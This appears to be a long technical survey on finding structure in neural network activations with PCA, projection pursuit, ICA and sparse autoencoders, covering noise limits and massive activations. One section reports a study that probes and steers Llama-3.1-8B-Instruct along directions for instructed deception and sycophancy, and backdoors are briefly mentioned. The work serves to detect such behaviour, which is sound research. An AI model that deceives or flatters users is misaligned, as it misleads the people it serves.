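The result for $\gamma \to 0$ is consistent with an excess kurtosis of 17 at a million samples, where $\gamma$ is only 0.004, because the theorem compares cumulative curves, and one sample in a million moves such a curve by only a millionth. Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, measured the departure from a Gaussian by the 2-Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance that points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the limit where $d/n$ stays fixed, the largest value over all projections of the noise is exactly $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.064 for a million samples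 in 4,096 dimensions. Moving one sample back from 64 standard deviations contributes a distance of $64/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is also 0.064. So by this measure the high-kurtosis direction is barely distinguishable from a Gaussian, even though its distance is nearly the largest that noise allows.

This makes the Wasserstein distance attractive as a projection index. The 1% cluster lies about 0.28 from a Gaussian, so it would exceed the noise limit with roughly 52,000 samples, about a fiftieth of the number needed with kurtosis.

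Mukherjee and colleagues prove that a search with this index can work. They assume that the data contain a few non-Gaussian dimensions, that the remaining dimensions are nearly Gaussian and independent of them, and that the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. If $d/n$ is below some small constant, the distance from a Gaussian measured in the sample is close to the true distance in every direction at once. Taking the best direction, then the best one perpendicular to it, and so on, recovers directions that lie mostly within the non-Gaussian part. The number of samples needs to grow only in proportion to $d$ rather than $d^2$. However, the theorem doesn't give a practical value for the constant, and it assumes that the search finds the best direction. They leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

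### What a search can reach

Data may have clusters, real or false, along a direction that no practical algorithm would find. Huang and colleagues describe exactly which projections of Gaussian noise a broad class of algorithms can find. In this class, which includes many gradient-based methods, a small change to the data changes the chosen direction by a proportionally small amount.

Huang and colleagues' result is simplest for the absolute values of the projected points. Each projected value can be pictured as the end of a random walk made of many tiny Gaussian steps. The algorithm can stretch or shrink the steps depending on the walk's current position, but at every moment the stretching factor's mean squared deviation from 1 must be at most $d/n$. The distributions these walks produce are the ones the algorithms can reach. With a million samples in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square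 change in the steps can be only about 6%. Huang and colleagues suggest treating any projection outside the reachable set as a sign of real structure. Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, study iterative algorithms for the same problem, including projections onto several directions at once.

Chance variation also makes real clusters hard to find. From a random start in 4,096 dimensions, the gradient of the kurtosis has a component of about 0.0001 towards the 1% cluster's direction. With a million samples, chance variation in that component is about 0.01, a hundred times larger, so the first steps are close to random with respect to the cluster. Starting from an activation in the cluster puts the search closer to the cluster's direction, but also on one of the single-sample false peaks.

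Finding the right direction is harder still when the low moments match a Gaussian's. In one case from the previous section, a third of the inputs split evenly to either side of the rest, and skewness and kurtosis were both zero in every direction. The lowest moment that shows such a split is the sixth, so at a random start the pull towards the right direction is weaker by a further factor of about 4,096. A direction that points at a single sample has an average sixth power of $d^3/n$, or about 69,000 for a million samples. Wasserstein distance does respond to this split, because it compares whole distributions, so the samples may well contain enough information to identify the direction, and the difficulty is in searching for it.

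Grozavescu and Girolami find a similar gap for the fourth moment. About $d/\kappa^2$ samples are enough, up to logarithms and constants, to recover a direction with true excess kurtosis $\kappa$, provided the search finds the lowest point of the clipped index. For two weakly separated clusters in even noise, $\kappa$ falls with the fourth power of the distance between them, so halving the distance multiplies the sufficient number of samples by 256 for the kurtosis search, but by only 16 for PCA. They say that nobody has proved a matching lower bound for the kurtosis search. Their own test for such a bound suggests that the harsher scaling comes from the method, because a likelihood-ratio test can tell two candidate directions apart with fewer samples.

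### Checks and their costs

The easiest check is to find the direction on one part of the data and measure its index on another. Along a direction that fits only noise, the new points are Gaussian, and the excess kurtosis of 500,000 such points will usually be within about 0.014 of zero. Splitting the data leaves fewer samples for the search, and halving a million samples doubles $d^2/n$ from 17 to 34. For language models, the split should also fall between documents, since tokens from the same text resemble each other. A group that exists in only one document will then fail the check even if it is real.

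Testing on held-out data can rule out a bad direction, but the search still has to find a good one. Grozavescu and Girolami added noise coordinates to data with two real clusters. With 800 held-out samples, a false direction could score higher than the true one. With 12,800, the true direction scored higher, but the search had never proposed it. Doubling the data barely changed the direction that the unrestricted search found. So when a direction fails the held-out check, that search has failed, but the data may still contain clusters.

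To measure how much structure the search finds when there is none, the analyst runs the same optimiser with the same settings on surrogate data, which are Gaussian with the same covariance and number of samples as the real data. If the real data were also Gaussian, they would have a 1% chance of scoring higher than all of 99 surrogate sets. The test takes a hundred times as much computation as a single search.

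However, whitened activations that vary in length but point in random directions can also score highly relative to Gaussian surrogates, because every projection has heavy tails. When the standard deviation of the squared length is half its mean, the excess kurtosis is about 0.75 in every direction. Surrogates that keep the real lengths and randomise the directions would rule this out. The right surrogate also depends on the method. In Grozavescu and Girolami's model, when the gap between the clusters is removed, the kurtosis search finds nothing, but PCA still finds a direction with extra variance.

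Repeated starts guard against stopping at a poor local peak. They also take computing time and make high scores more likely in pure noise, so the surrogate searches need the same number of starts. Grozavescu and Girolami found that 512 times as many restarts changed the signal strength at which their search succeeded by about 6% at most. That is reassuring for their search, which was restricted to a known subspace. Agreement between starts on the same data is weak evidence that a direction is real, because false peaks are as repeatable as real ones. Agreement between searches on separate halves of the data is stronger evidence, since unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

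A formal test can estimate how many non-Gaussian directions there are. Radojicic and Nordhausen compare two scatter matrices, a method in which all the Gaussian directions share one eigenvalue. Their bootstrap test checks a proposed number of non-Gaussian directions against resampled data, and repeating it for different numbers gives an estimate. They warn that the version of the test based on fourth moments makes strong assumptions about the tails and is not robust to outliers. That version also has little to detect in thousands of dimensions, because the 1% cluster barely changes the eigenvalue of its direction. For the Wasserstein search, Mukherjee and colleagues offer a stopping rule that works if the non-Gaussian directions are few and all clearly non-Gaussian.

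Reducing the dimension before searching addresses the problem directly. With a million samples, going from 4,096 dimensions to 100 lowers $d^2/n$ from 17 to 0.01. But PCA keeps the directions with the most variance and may discard the one that separates the cluster. A random projection to 100 dimensions doesn't favor high-variance directions, but it shrinks every separation between groups. If the noise is equal in every direction, two groups six standard deviations apart would end up less than one standard deviation apart.

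Grozavescu and Girolami measured how strong a signal must be for PCA to estimate an unknown subspace. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 samples, PCA needed a signal strength of 2.2 to capture the right direction in its subspace, while a search given the true subspace needed 0.92 to find the direction within it. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 samples, PCA needed 0.22 and the search needed 0.49. In their baseline tests, the two needed the same signal strength at about $0.6d^2$ samples, but that number of samples fell a hundredfold when the clusters lay along the direction with the most variance.

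Searching only within a subspace known in advance avoids this problem. Grozavescu and Girolami prove that if everything outside the subspace is independent Gaussian noise, restricting a search for low-kurtosis directions to it loses nothing, because mixing noise into a direction only brings its kurtosis closer to zero. In their setting, the subspace comes from a known model of how the measurements arise. In a neural network, the weights of a later layer might supply one, since they determine which activation directions affect that layer. An analyst can choose those directions without looking at the activations.

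## What fills the leading principal components of trained networks

The calculations so far used a hundred Gaussian directions of variance 100 to represent everything else that varies in a network's activations. In real language models, the variance is more concentrated. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and found that PC1 alone accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in each model's middle layer.

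### A few enormous activations

Most of that variance comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Early layers produce them, and they act as attention sinks. Each token in a transformer gathers information from earlier tokens using attention weights that must add up to one, even when there is nothing useful to gather. Massive activations draw the unneeded weight towards tokens where it does little harm.

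The variance formula for a small cluster explains why a few tokens are enough. Suppose a share $p$ of the tokens lie a distance $M$ from the rest along one direction, and let $V$ be the variance in all the other directions added together. PC1's share of the total is then about

$$w_1 = \frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2 + V}.$$

In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens had very large activations and $w_1$ was 96.85%, which gives $M \approx 47\sqrt{V}$. An ordinary activation lies roughly $\sqrt{V}$ from the average in the other directions, so about one token in seventy lies about 47 times as far out, and these tokens account for nearly all the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1.9% of tokens had very large activations and $w_1$ was 99.89%, which gives $M \approx 220\sqrt{V}$.

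PCA does find an outlier group here, and that group pushes everything else down the ranking. Searching for high kurtosis instead of high variance would return the same direction first, because a group of 1.4% this far from the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 66, ten times that of the 1% cluster in the worked example. Scaling the activations to a common length, as some researchers do before ICA, deals with the problem more directly.

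$w_1$ also depends on passage length. Delisle and Tan's main figures use Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. Each passage has its own massive activations, so longer passages contain proportionally fewer. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, PC1 explained 88% of the variance with 128-token passages, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049. This roughly matches the formula. For small $p$, the ratio $w_1/(1-w_1)$ is proportional to $p$, so it should fall by a factor of 4 at 512 tokens and 16 at 2,049, and the measured factors are about 3.5 and 14.

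Training creates the imbalance. Delisle and Tan ran the same 65,705 tokens through every layer of Pythia-160M and through three copies of the network with random weights.

| Where in Pythia-160M | PC1, trained | PC2, trained | PC1, untrained (range of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.2% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% |
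| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 5 | 92.8% | 0.8% | 3.7–4.4% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% | 0.9% | 4.1–4.4% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 1.2% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% |

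In the untrained networks, PC1 explains less than about 5% of the variance at every layer. In the trained network, its share climbs from 21% to 93% between layers 1 and 3, stays near 93% through the middle layers, and drops to 6% once the final normalisation rescales each activation. A scatterplot of the first two components at layer 4 would cover 94% of the variance but omit nearly 90% of the variation among ordinary tokens, because PC2 explains only about a ninth of the variance that remains after PC1.

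PC1's share of the variance can also differ widely between layers. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, it was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. If an analyst finds clusters in the leading components of a late layer but not a middle one, the only reason may be that massive activations dominate the middle layer's leading components and not the late layer's.

### Leaving out the first token

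The first token often has a massive activation. Leaving it out before running PCA solves this problem in some models but not in others.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no opening marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
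| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

The opening marker is a special token that Llama's software normally places before every text. When it is present, the massive activations are mostly at its position, and dropping that position removes them. Without the marker, some of them appear at later positions. Gemma-2-2B needs slightly different treatment. Dropping all its special tokens lowers PC1's share to 15%, and running the model without an opening marker lowers it to 9%.

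The share of large tokens suggests why the remedy fails for Pythia and Qwen. In passages of this length, about 1.3% of tokens come first, which is close to the 1.4% of tokens that are large in GPT-2. The share of large tokens is higher in Qwen-2.5-7B (1.9%) and Pythia-1.4B (2.9%), so some of them must be in later positions, including more than half of Pythia's.

Filtering by length doesn't require knowing where the massive activations occur. In an early layer of another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed every activation more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8% of the tokens and lowered PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. But an unusually long activation might belong to the rare group an analyst is looking for, so the analyst needs to examine the discarded tokens separately.

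Vision models have the same problem. DINOv2-base divides an image into patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens, and its PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance. In a version with registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store such values instead, PC1 accounted for 4%.

### Error that the usual score hides

Massive activations also distort the usual score for a sparse autoencoder. That score is the fraction of the variance its reconstruction leaves unexplained, or FVU. Error along PC1 and error outside it add up, so

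$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

An SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, since doing so is the quickest way to reduce squared error. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888, so the right-hand side is about 890. The SAE left 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, and multiplying by 890 gives 33%. The SAE therefore missed a third of the variance outside PC1, even though it explained 99.96% of the total. An SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and nothing else would have explained 99.89%.

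The correction is smaller where PC1 is less dominant. It is about 32 for GPT-2 and about 3 for Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 explains 69% of the variance.

A few components do not capture the variance outside PC1 either. Delisle and Tan found that, in nine models, the next 64 principal components left 34–74% of the remaining variance unexplained. Selecting the best 64 components separately for each token reduced this to 21–64%, and SAEs with 64 active features per token reduced it to 12–32%. So different tokens vary along different directions, and one small set of components used for all tokens misses much of that variation.

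### Features that differ from run to run

SAEs should be good at finding directions that only a few inputs use, but a dominant PC1 interferes with that as well. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE could learn one feature along $v$, or it could learn the pair

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u.$$

Equal amounts of $d_+$ and $d_-$ sum to a multiple of $v$ because their components along $u$ cancel, so the pair reconstructs PC1 exactly for any $u$. The SAEs in the main experiments limited how many features could be active at once but not how strongly they could activate, so their training didn't favour any particular $u$. Two runs on the same data can therefore learn different choices of $u$.

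Researchers often rank SAE features by how much the model's prediction error rises when they set a feature to zero. This ranking puts features like these at the top, because removing one member of the pair leaves the other's component along $u$ uncancelled. If $\theta$ is 80 degrees and the activation's component along PC1 is $a$, the resulting error along $u$ has a squared size of about $8a^2$, even though the original activation had no component along $u$. Removing both members leaves an error with a squared size of only $a^2$.

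In five of the models, roughly 44 to 48 of the 50 features that appeared most important had no close match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan fixed this by subtracting PC1 from each activation, training the SAE on what remained and adding PC1 back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Pythia-160M, removing one component raised the share from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 gave no consistent further gain, so the problem came from a single direction. Error outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% elsewhere. Even after the correction, only about half to two-thirds of the features in the whole dictionary recurred.

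The correction also made feature edits more effective in some models. Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features aligned with PC1, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively. Under either ranking, it never worked in Pythia-160M and worked about 65% of the time in Gemma-2-2B. The failures in the first three models were at least partly due to how features were selected, since the useful features were already in the dictionary.

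### Easy features and hard features

Controlled experiments suggest that, even without massive activations, the leading components don't necessarily show what a network uses most. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute easy and hard features of their inputs. The networks learned to compute both equally well, but the easy features accounted for more of the variance in their activations.

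This is possible because a later layer can compensate for the difference in scale. Suppose a network represents an easy yes-or-no feature as +5 or −5 along one direction and a hard one as +1 or −1 along another. If the next layer multiplies the first by 0.2 and the second by 1, both contribute +1 or −1 to the output, so they matter equally to what the network does. But the easy feature has a variance of 25 and the hard one a variance of 1, so the easy feature accounts for 96% of their combined variance.

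Learning order partly explains the bias. Networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and the features they learn first tend to dominate the activations. *Representation biases* (2025) recounts that training a network on the complex feature before introducing the simple one narrows the gap between them.

Another reason may be that a network has more ways to represent a hard feature. In these experiments, an easy feature is a linear one, which the network can compute as a weighted sum of its inputs. All the natural ways to represent such a feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, whereas a nonlinear feature can have representations that are not.

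The smallest example is a network that decides whether two inputs $s$ and $t$, each +1 or −1, are equal. It could use two units, one that outputs $s+t$ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and one that does the same for $-(s+t)$. Their outputs are (2, 0) when both inputs are +1, (0, 2) when both are −1, and (0, 0) when the inputs differ. Adding the two outputs gives the answer. Replacing $s+t$ with $s-t$ works just as well, but the outputs are then (0, 0) when the inputs are equal. The first version gives the two unequal cases the same activations and the second gives them different ones, so no linear transformation can turn the first version's activations into the second's.

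For the same two units, PCA ranks the answer second if all four combinations of inputs are equally common. The direction that adds the two outputs has a variance of 0.5, while the perpendicular direction, which subtracts them, has a variance of 1 and is therefore PC1. It separates (2, 0) from (0, 2), even though the inputs are equal in both cases and the answer is the same. The answer itself appears on PC2, with a third of the total variance. This circuit, which is not one of Lampinen and colleagues' networks, shows that computing a hard feature can leave behind variation unrelated to the result.

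How much of the representation a feature takes up also depends on how common it is in the training data and on its position in a sequence. *Representation biases* adds that other researchers have since observed similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. A behaviour that was rare in training and takes several steps to compute would tend to take up less of the representation for both reasons, which would make it harder to find, however much it mattered when it occurred.

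Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, tested the link between variance and behaviour by intervening on the components. They trained a recurrent network, which updates the same set of units at every time step, to control an agent moving along a track. The agent earned a reward for stopping in one zone. On half the trials nothing marked the zone, so the network had to track the agent's position by adding up its speed.

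The first two components traced a loop that corresponded to position on the track. When Hawes and Nolan fixed both components at values from far outside the reward zone, the agent never stopped. When they used values from the zone or just before it, the agent stopped everywhere. In this agent, the leading components carried the information that guided behaviour, as they do in some models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off).

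Keeping the first four components was enough to track position but not to perform well. Near-perfect performance took 15 components at familiar speeds and more than 35 at unfamiliar ones. The sixth component had only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it fixed cut performance on the unmarked trials by 93%. The third appeared important only when the agent moved at speeds it had not met in training. Hawes and Nolan checked that these interventions kept the activity within its usual range, which makes it unlikely that the interventions simply broke the network. The detailed results come from one representative agent, but the interventions had similar effects in others.

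If the sixth principal component can be essential in a small network that only has to stop in the right place, there's little reason to expect two or three to be enough for a language model, which has to represent many more things at once.

### Directions for deception, high stakes and sycophancy

One can see what the leading components omit by plotting the same activations twice, first on those components and then along a direction fitted with labels. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

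For deception, they instructed the model to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it the opening words of a true statement as its own reply. They compared only the activations on those words, which were identical in both conditions. For high stakes, they used user requests that described either serious or everyday situations. For sycophancy, a user who claimed to be a professor stated a belief, and the reply either went along with a false belief or stated the truth. Some of the truthful replies agreed with a user who was right, so agreement alone did not distinguish the two groups.

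The direction fitted with labels was the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio scored this direction by the probability that a random example with the behaviour lies further along it than a random example without the behaviour. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

| Behaviour | Layer (of 32) | Held-out examples of the same kind | Other datasets |
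|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.654 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.962 | 0.737 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.928 | 0.802 |

Each of the three behaviours therefore has a direction that separates the groups well, at least on examples like those used to find it. Bajwa and Poesio show the principal components only as scatterplots and give no score for any of the behaviours, so their comparison does not show how much PCA misses.

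The scores allow a rough estimate of how much variance each distinction adds. If each group is Gaussian along the direction with the same spread, the high-stakes score of 0.962 corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations between the group averages, and the sycophancy score of 0.928 to about 2.1. If the groups are also equal in size, a gap of $\delta$ standard deviations multiplies the variance along the direction by $1 + \delta^2/4$, which is about 2.6 for high stakes and 2.1 for sycophancy. Any two unrelated directions with more variance than that would be the plot's two axes instead.

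The sycophancy examples cover cities, Spanish translations, companies and general claims, and the difference between a sentence about Kyrgyzstan and a sentence in Spanish could well exceed the difference between flattery and candour. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels whatever the groups have in common, including their mix of topics, but PCA has no such step. PCA probably has its best chance with deception, where the groups hardly overlapped and every statement appeared in both conditions.

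Massive activations are unlikely to dominate these plots, because Bajwa and Poesio averaged each example over selected tokens in the messages themselves, which leaves out the opening marker. In the base version of the same model, leaving out the first position reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3%. If they had averaged over every token, PC1 might have mainly reflected text length, since a massive activation affects the average more in a short text than in a long one.

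A direction fitted with labels is also an imperfect benchmark for PCA. The deception direction scored 0.992 on one new dataset, in which the replies were again identical and only the instructions differed. It scored only 0.654 on another, in which the model played characters with a reason to lie and the honest and deceptive replies differed. The direction may reflect the effect of being told to deceive more than deception itself.

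Adding these directions to the model's activations had mixed effects on the text it wrote. On requests like those in the training set, a strong push along the high-stakes direction raised an AI judge's rating of how urgently the model responded from 4.1 to 7.5 out of 10. On real conversations from another dataset, the same push raised the rating only from 1.7 to 2.4 and made the text less coherent. Bajwa and Poesio did not check the judge against human ratings, and each figure averages only 24 responses. Still, the results suggest that a direction can predict a behaviour well and yet may do little to produce it.

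### When PC1 matters without carrying content

For massive activations the situation is reversed. PC1 reveals almost nothing about what a text means, yet the model can depend on it heavily.

Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on the activations of eight models to recognise sentiment, news topic and emotion. Random guessing would average about 35% accuracy across four such tasks. Classifiers that used PC1 alone reached 38–40%, and those that used the whole activation reached 79–86%. Removing PC1 from the activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

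PC1 carries some information about a token's position in the text and how common the token is. In Pythia-1.4B, the size of a token's PC1 value has a rank correlation of about 0.54 with its frequency, although a linear fit from PC1 explains almost none of the variation in log frequency. The PC1 value also has a correlation above 0.999 with the length of the activation vector.

Delisle and Tan tested whether the models relied on PC1 by replacing each token's PC1 value with the average over all tokens and then running the rest of the network. The table gives the resulting prediction error (lower is better) in nats, a logarithmic unit.

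| Model | Unchanged | PC1 at its overall average | PC1 at the average for that position | Random direction at its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

An error of 2.58 nats is like choosing evenly among about 13 tokens, and an error of 8.44 nats is like choosing evenly among about 4,600. Flattening this one direction therefore ruins Qwen-2.5-7B, while flattening a random direction has almost no effect.

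For GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the average value for each position repaired nearly all the damage. These models need a very large value in the right place, but it can be the same for every text. For Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, restoring these averages was not enough, which fits the earlier finding that many of their massive activations occur after the first token.

The damage from removing PC1 can also begin well before the layer where an analyst collects activations. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 direction from the output that one early part of Llama-3.1-8B adds to the residual stream, the error rose from 2.6 to 10.9 nats. Restoring the original PC1 value at layer 16 hardly helped, because the layers in between had already run without it. An analyst can omit PC1 when searching for clusters, but has to keep it when running the model to test whether those clusters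 affect its behaviour.

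## Searching for non-Gaussian directions in three language models

ICA ignores variance, so a dominant PC1 should be less of an obstacle to it than to PCA. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to every layer of the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Earlier attempts had often used off-the-shelf software, which tends to fail on activations like these. Liu and Han wanted a version that worked reliably and needed much less computing power than training SAEs. They say that training Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

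### The procedure

For each layer, Liu and Han did the following:

1. Run the model on documents from a public collection of 10,000, cut to at most 1,024 tokens each, and record the activations at a million randomly chosen token positions.
2. Divide each activation by its length.
3. Subtract the average and whiten the result.
4. Rotate the axes with FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, until the coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible.
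5. If the axes have not settled by then, halve the number of components and fit again.

After the second step, tokens with massive activations still form a group because they point in their own direction, but they no longer lie dozens of times further out than the other tokens.

FastICA needs a measure of distance from a Gaussian. Liu and Han used the log-cosh index, which for a direction $w$ and whitened activations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is

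$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\cosh(w^\top z_i).$$

For a Gaussian of variance 1, the average of $\log\cosh$ is about 0.375. Heavy tails lower it and an even split into two clusters raises it, and FastICA can find either kind of direction. For large values, $\log\cosh$ grows linearly, so a single outlying token affects the average much less than it affects kurtosis.

Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so by the $d^2/n$ formula, a direction aimed at one noise token among a million has an excess kurtosis of about 5.3. The 1% cluster in the worked example has 6.6, only slightly higher. The log-cosh index distinguishes the two much better, because the cluster lowers the average by about 0.04 and the single token lowers it by less than 0.001.

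### Getting the search to settle

FastICA adjusts all the axes repeatedly and normally stops when none of them turns by more than a set angle in one step, here a little under one degree. In a fit with hundreds of axes, a single axis that keeps turning is enough to make the whole layer fail this test. Liu and Han therefore added a relaxed rule that accepts a layer when 95% of its axes have settled, and flagged the rest as unstable.

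The table gives the number of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers that passed.

| Activations used | Raw, strict rule | Divided by length, strict rule | Raw, relaxed rule | Divided by length, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, dividing by length raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8, and the relaxed rule raised it to 10, which makes ICA usable on most of the network. But passing the test shows only that the optimiser stopped moving, not that the directions are real. Nine layers also passed with only 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, and with so few points per dimension, a search can find almost any shape in noise.

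Halving the number of components makes it harder to find what PCA misses. When FastICA runs with fewer components than dimensions, it normally whitens only the principal components with the most variance and drops the rest. The search therefore probably excluded the low-variance directions in the layers that were hardest to fit.

The directions that Liu and Han released come from different runs. The model card for the ICA Lens fit of GPT-2 lists 5.5 million tokens and 20 iterations at every layer, whereas the GPT-2 test in which 10 layers passed averaged about 228 iterations per layer. The card for the Gemma 2 2B fit lists a million tokens and 50 iterations. Neither card gives convergence figures, so users will need to check whether the directions have converged.

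### How non-Gaussian the directions are

At every layer of the three models, random directions had an excess kurtosis close to zero, the directions in public SAEs had a higher one, and the ICA directions had the highest. Liu and Han show this only as curves, but they also list the excess kurtosis of 150 randomly drawn components, 50 from each model. In that list, the median is about 24 for GPT-2 Small, 17 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen, several times the value for the 1% cluster.

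Finding directions that look less Gaussian than random ones proves little, because a search would also find such directions in a sample of Gaussian noise. Liu and Han report no check on held-out documents or surrogate data. They measured kurtosis on a million token positions from the same collection of documents they used for fitting.

The published numbers still allow a rough check for false single-token peaks. Such a peak would have a kurtosis of 0.6 in GPT-2, which all but one of the 50 components exceed, and 5.3 in Gemma, which all but six of the 47 components from the residual stream exceed. (The other three Gemma components come from the embedding, the table of starting vectors for tokens.) This doesn't rule out false peaks from repeated text, because if repeated boilerplate gives $m$ tokens nearly the same activation, the false kurtosis is about $m$ times as high.

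Two findings suggest that most components are not artefacts of single tokens. First, Liu and Han found that around 20 tokens typically scored at least half as high as a component's top token. If a direction in Gemma pointed at one noise token, that token would lie 48 standard deviations from the mean and the others would almost certainly lie within 6, so no other token would reach half the top score. Second, the components gave high scores on newly written sentences, as the labelling tests below show.

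The comparison with SAEs is less convincing, because each component has two kinds of direction and Liu and Han compared one kind with the other. Projecting an activation onto a component's *reading direction* measures the component. Changing the component moves the activation along its *writing direction*. Suppose one coordinate contains a signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives the signal, but changing the signal changes only the first coordinate. In general, the writing direction is proportional to the covariance matrix $S$ times the reading direction.

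Liu and Han measured kurtosis along ICA's reading directions but along the SAEs' decoder directions, which are writing directions. A projection onto a writing direction keeps noise that a reading direction would cancel, and this noise makes the projection look more Gaussian. This gave ICA an advantage in the comparison. It had another because it was the only method that had searched these documents for non-Gaussian directions.

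### What the components respond to

Annotators labelled the 150 random components. Liu and Han call them experts but don't say who they were. For each component, an annotator looked at the highest-scoring tokens in context and proposed a label. The annotator then wrote sentences that should score highly if the label was right, along with similar sentences that should not.

One GPT-2 component, labelled "After", scored −22.4 on the word "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so only the size of the score matters. The component scored just as strongly on "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", where the word has a different meaning. A component labelled "Gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence of advice to video-game players and 0.2 on a grammatically identical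 sentence about a dinner.

The annotators labelled 127 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, and could not label the other 8. A second expert wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of the labels supported and 6 partly supported. This expert could see the original labels, so the check was not blind. Some revisions made the labels much narrower. For example, a component labelled "Scientific research, Citation" turned out to track the full stop after the title in a reference list.

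It's hard to judge how good 127 high-confidence labels out of 150 is, because nobody labelled PCA, SAE or random directions in the same way. Within ICA, only one of the ten components with an excess kurtosis between −1.5 and 1.5 received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. This fits the idea that non-Gaussian directions are easier to interpret, although the annotators could see each component's kurtosis while they worked. Some of the components that nobody could label may be the arbitrary axes that ICA returns for dimensions of Gaussian noise.

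### A preference for short patterns

Of the 143 components that the annotators assigned to a type, 98 concerned a single word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. Liu and Han then tested more systematically how much preceding text each component needs. They took the component's highest-scoring tokens, cut the text to the last *n* tokens, for each *n* from 1 to 11, and ran the model again. The component's *effective receptive field* is the shortest length at which it was again among the 15 strongest, with the same sign.

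Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context. The rank correlations in the three models ranged from −0.41 to −0.50. These are some of the components from the random sample:

| Label | Model | Tokens of context needed | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | GPT-2 Small | 1.0 | 298 |
| Data | Gemma 2 2B | 1.0 | 234 |
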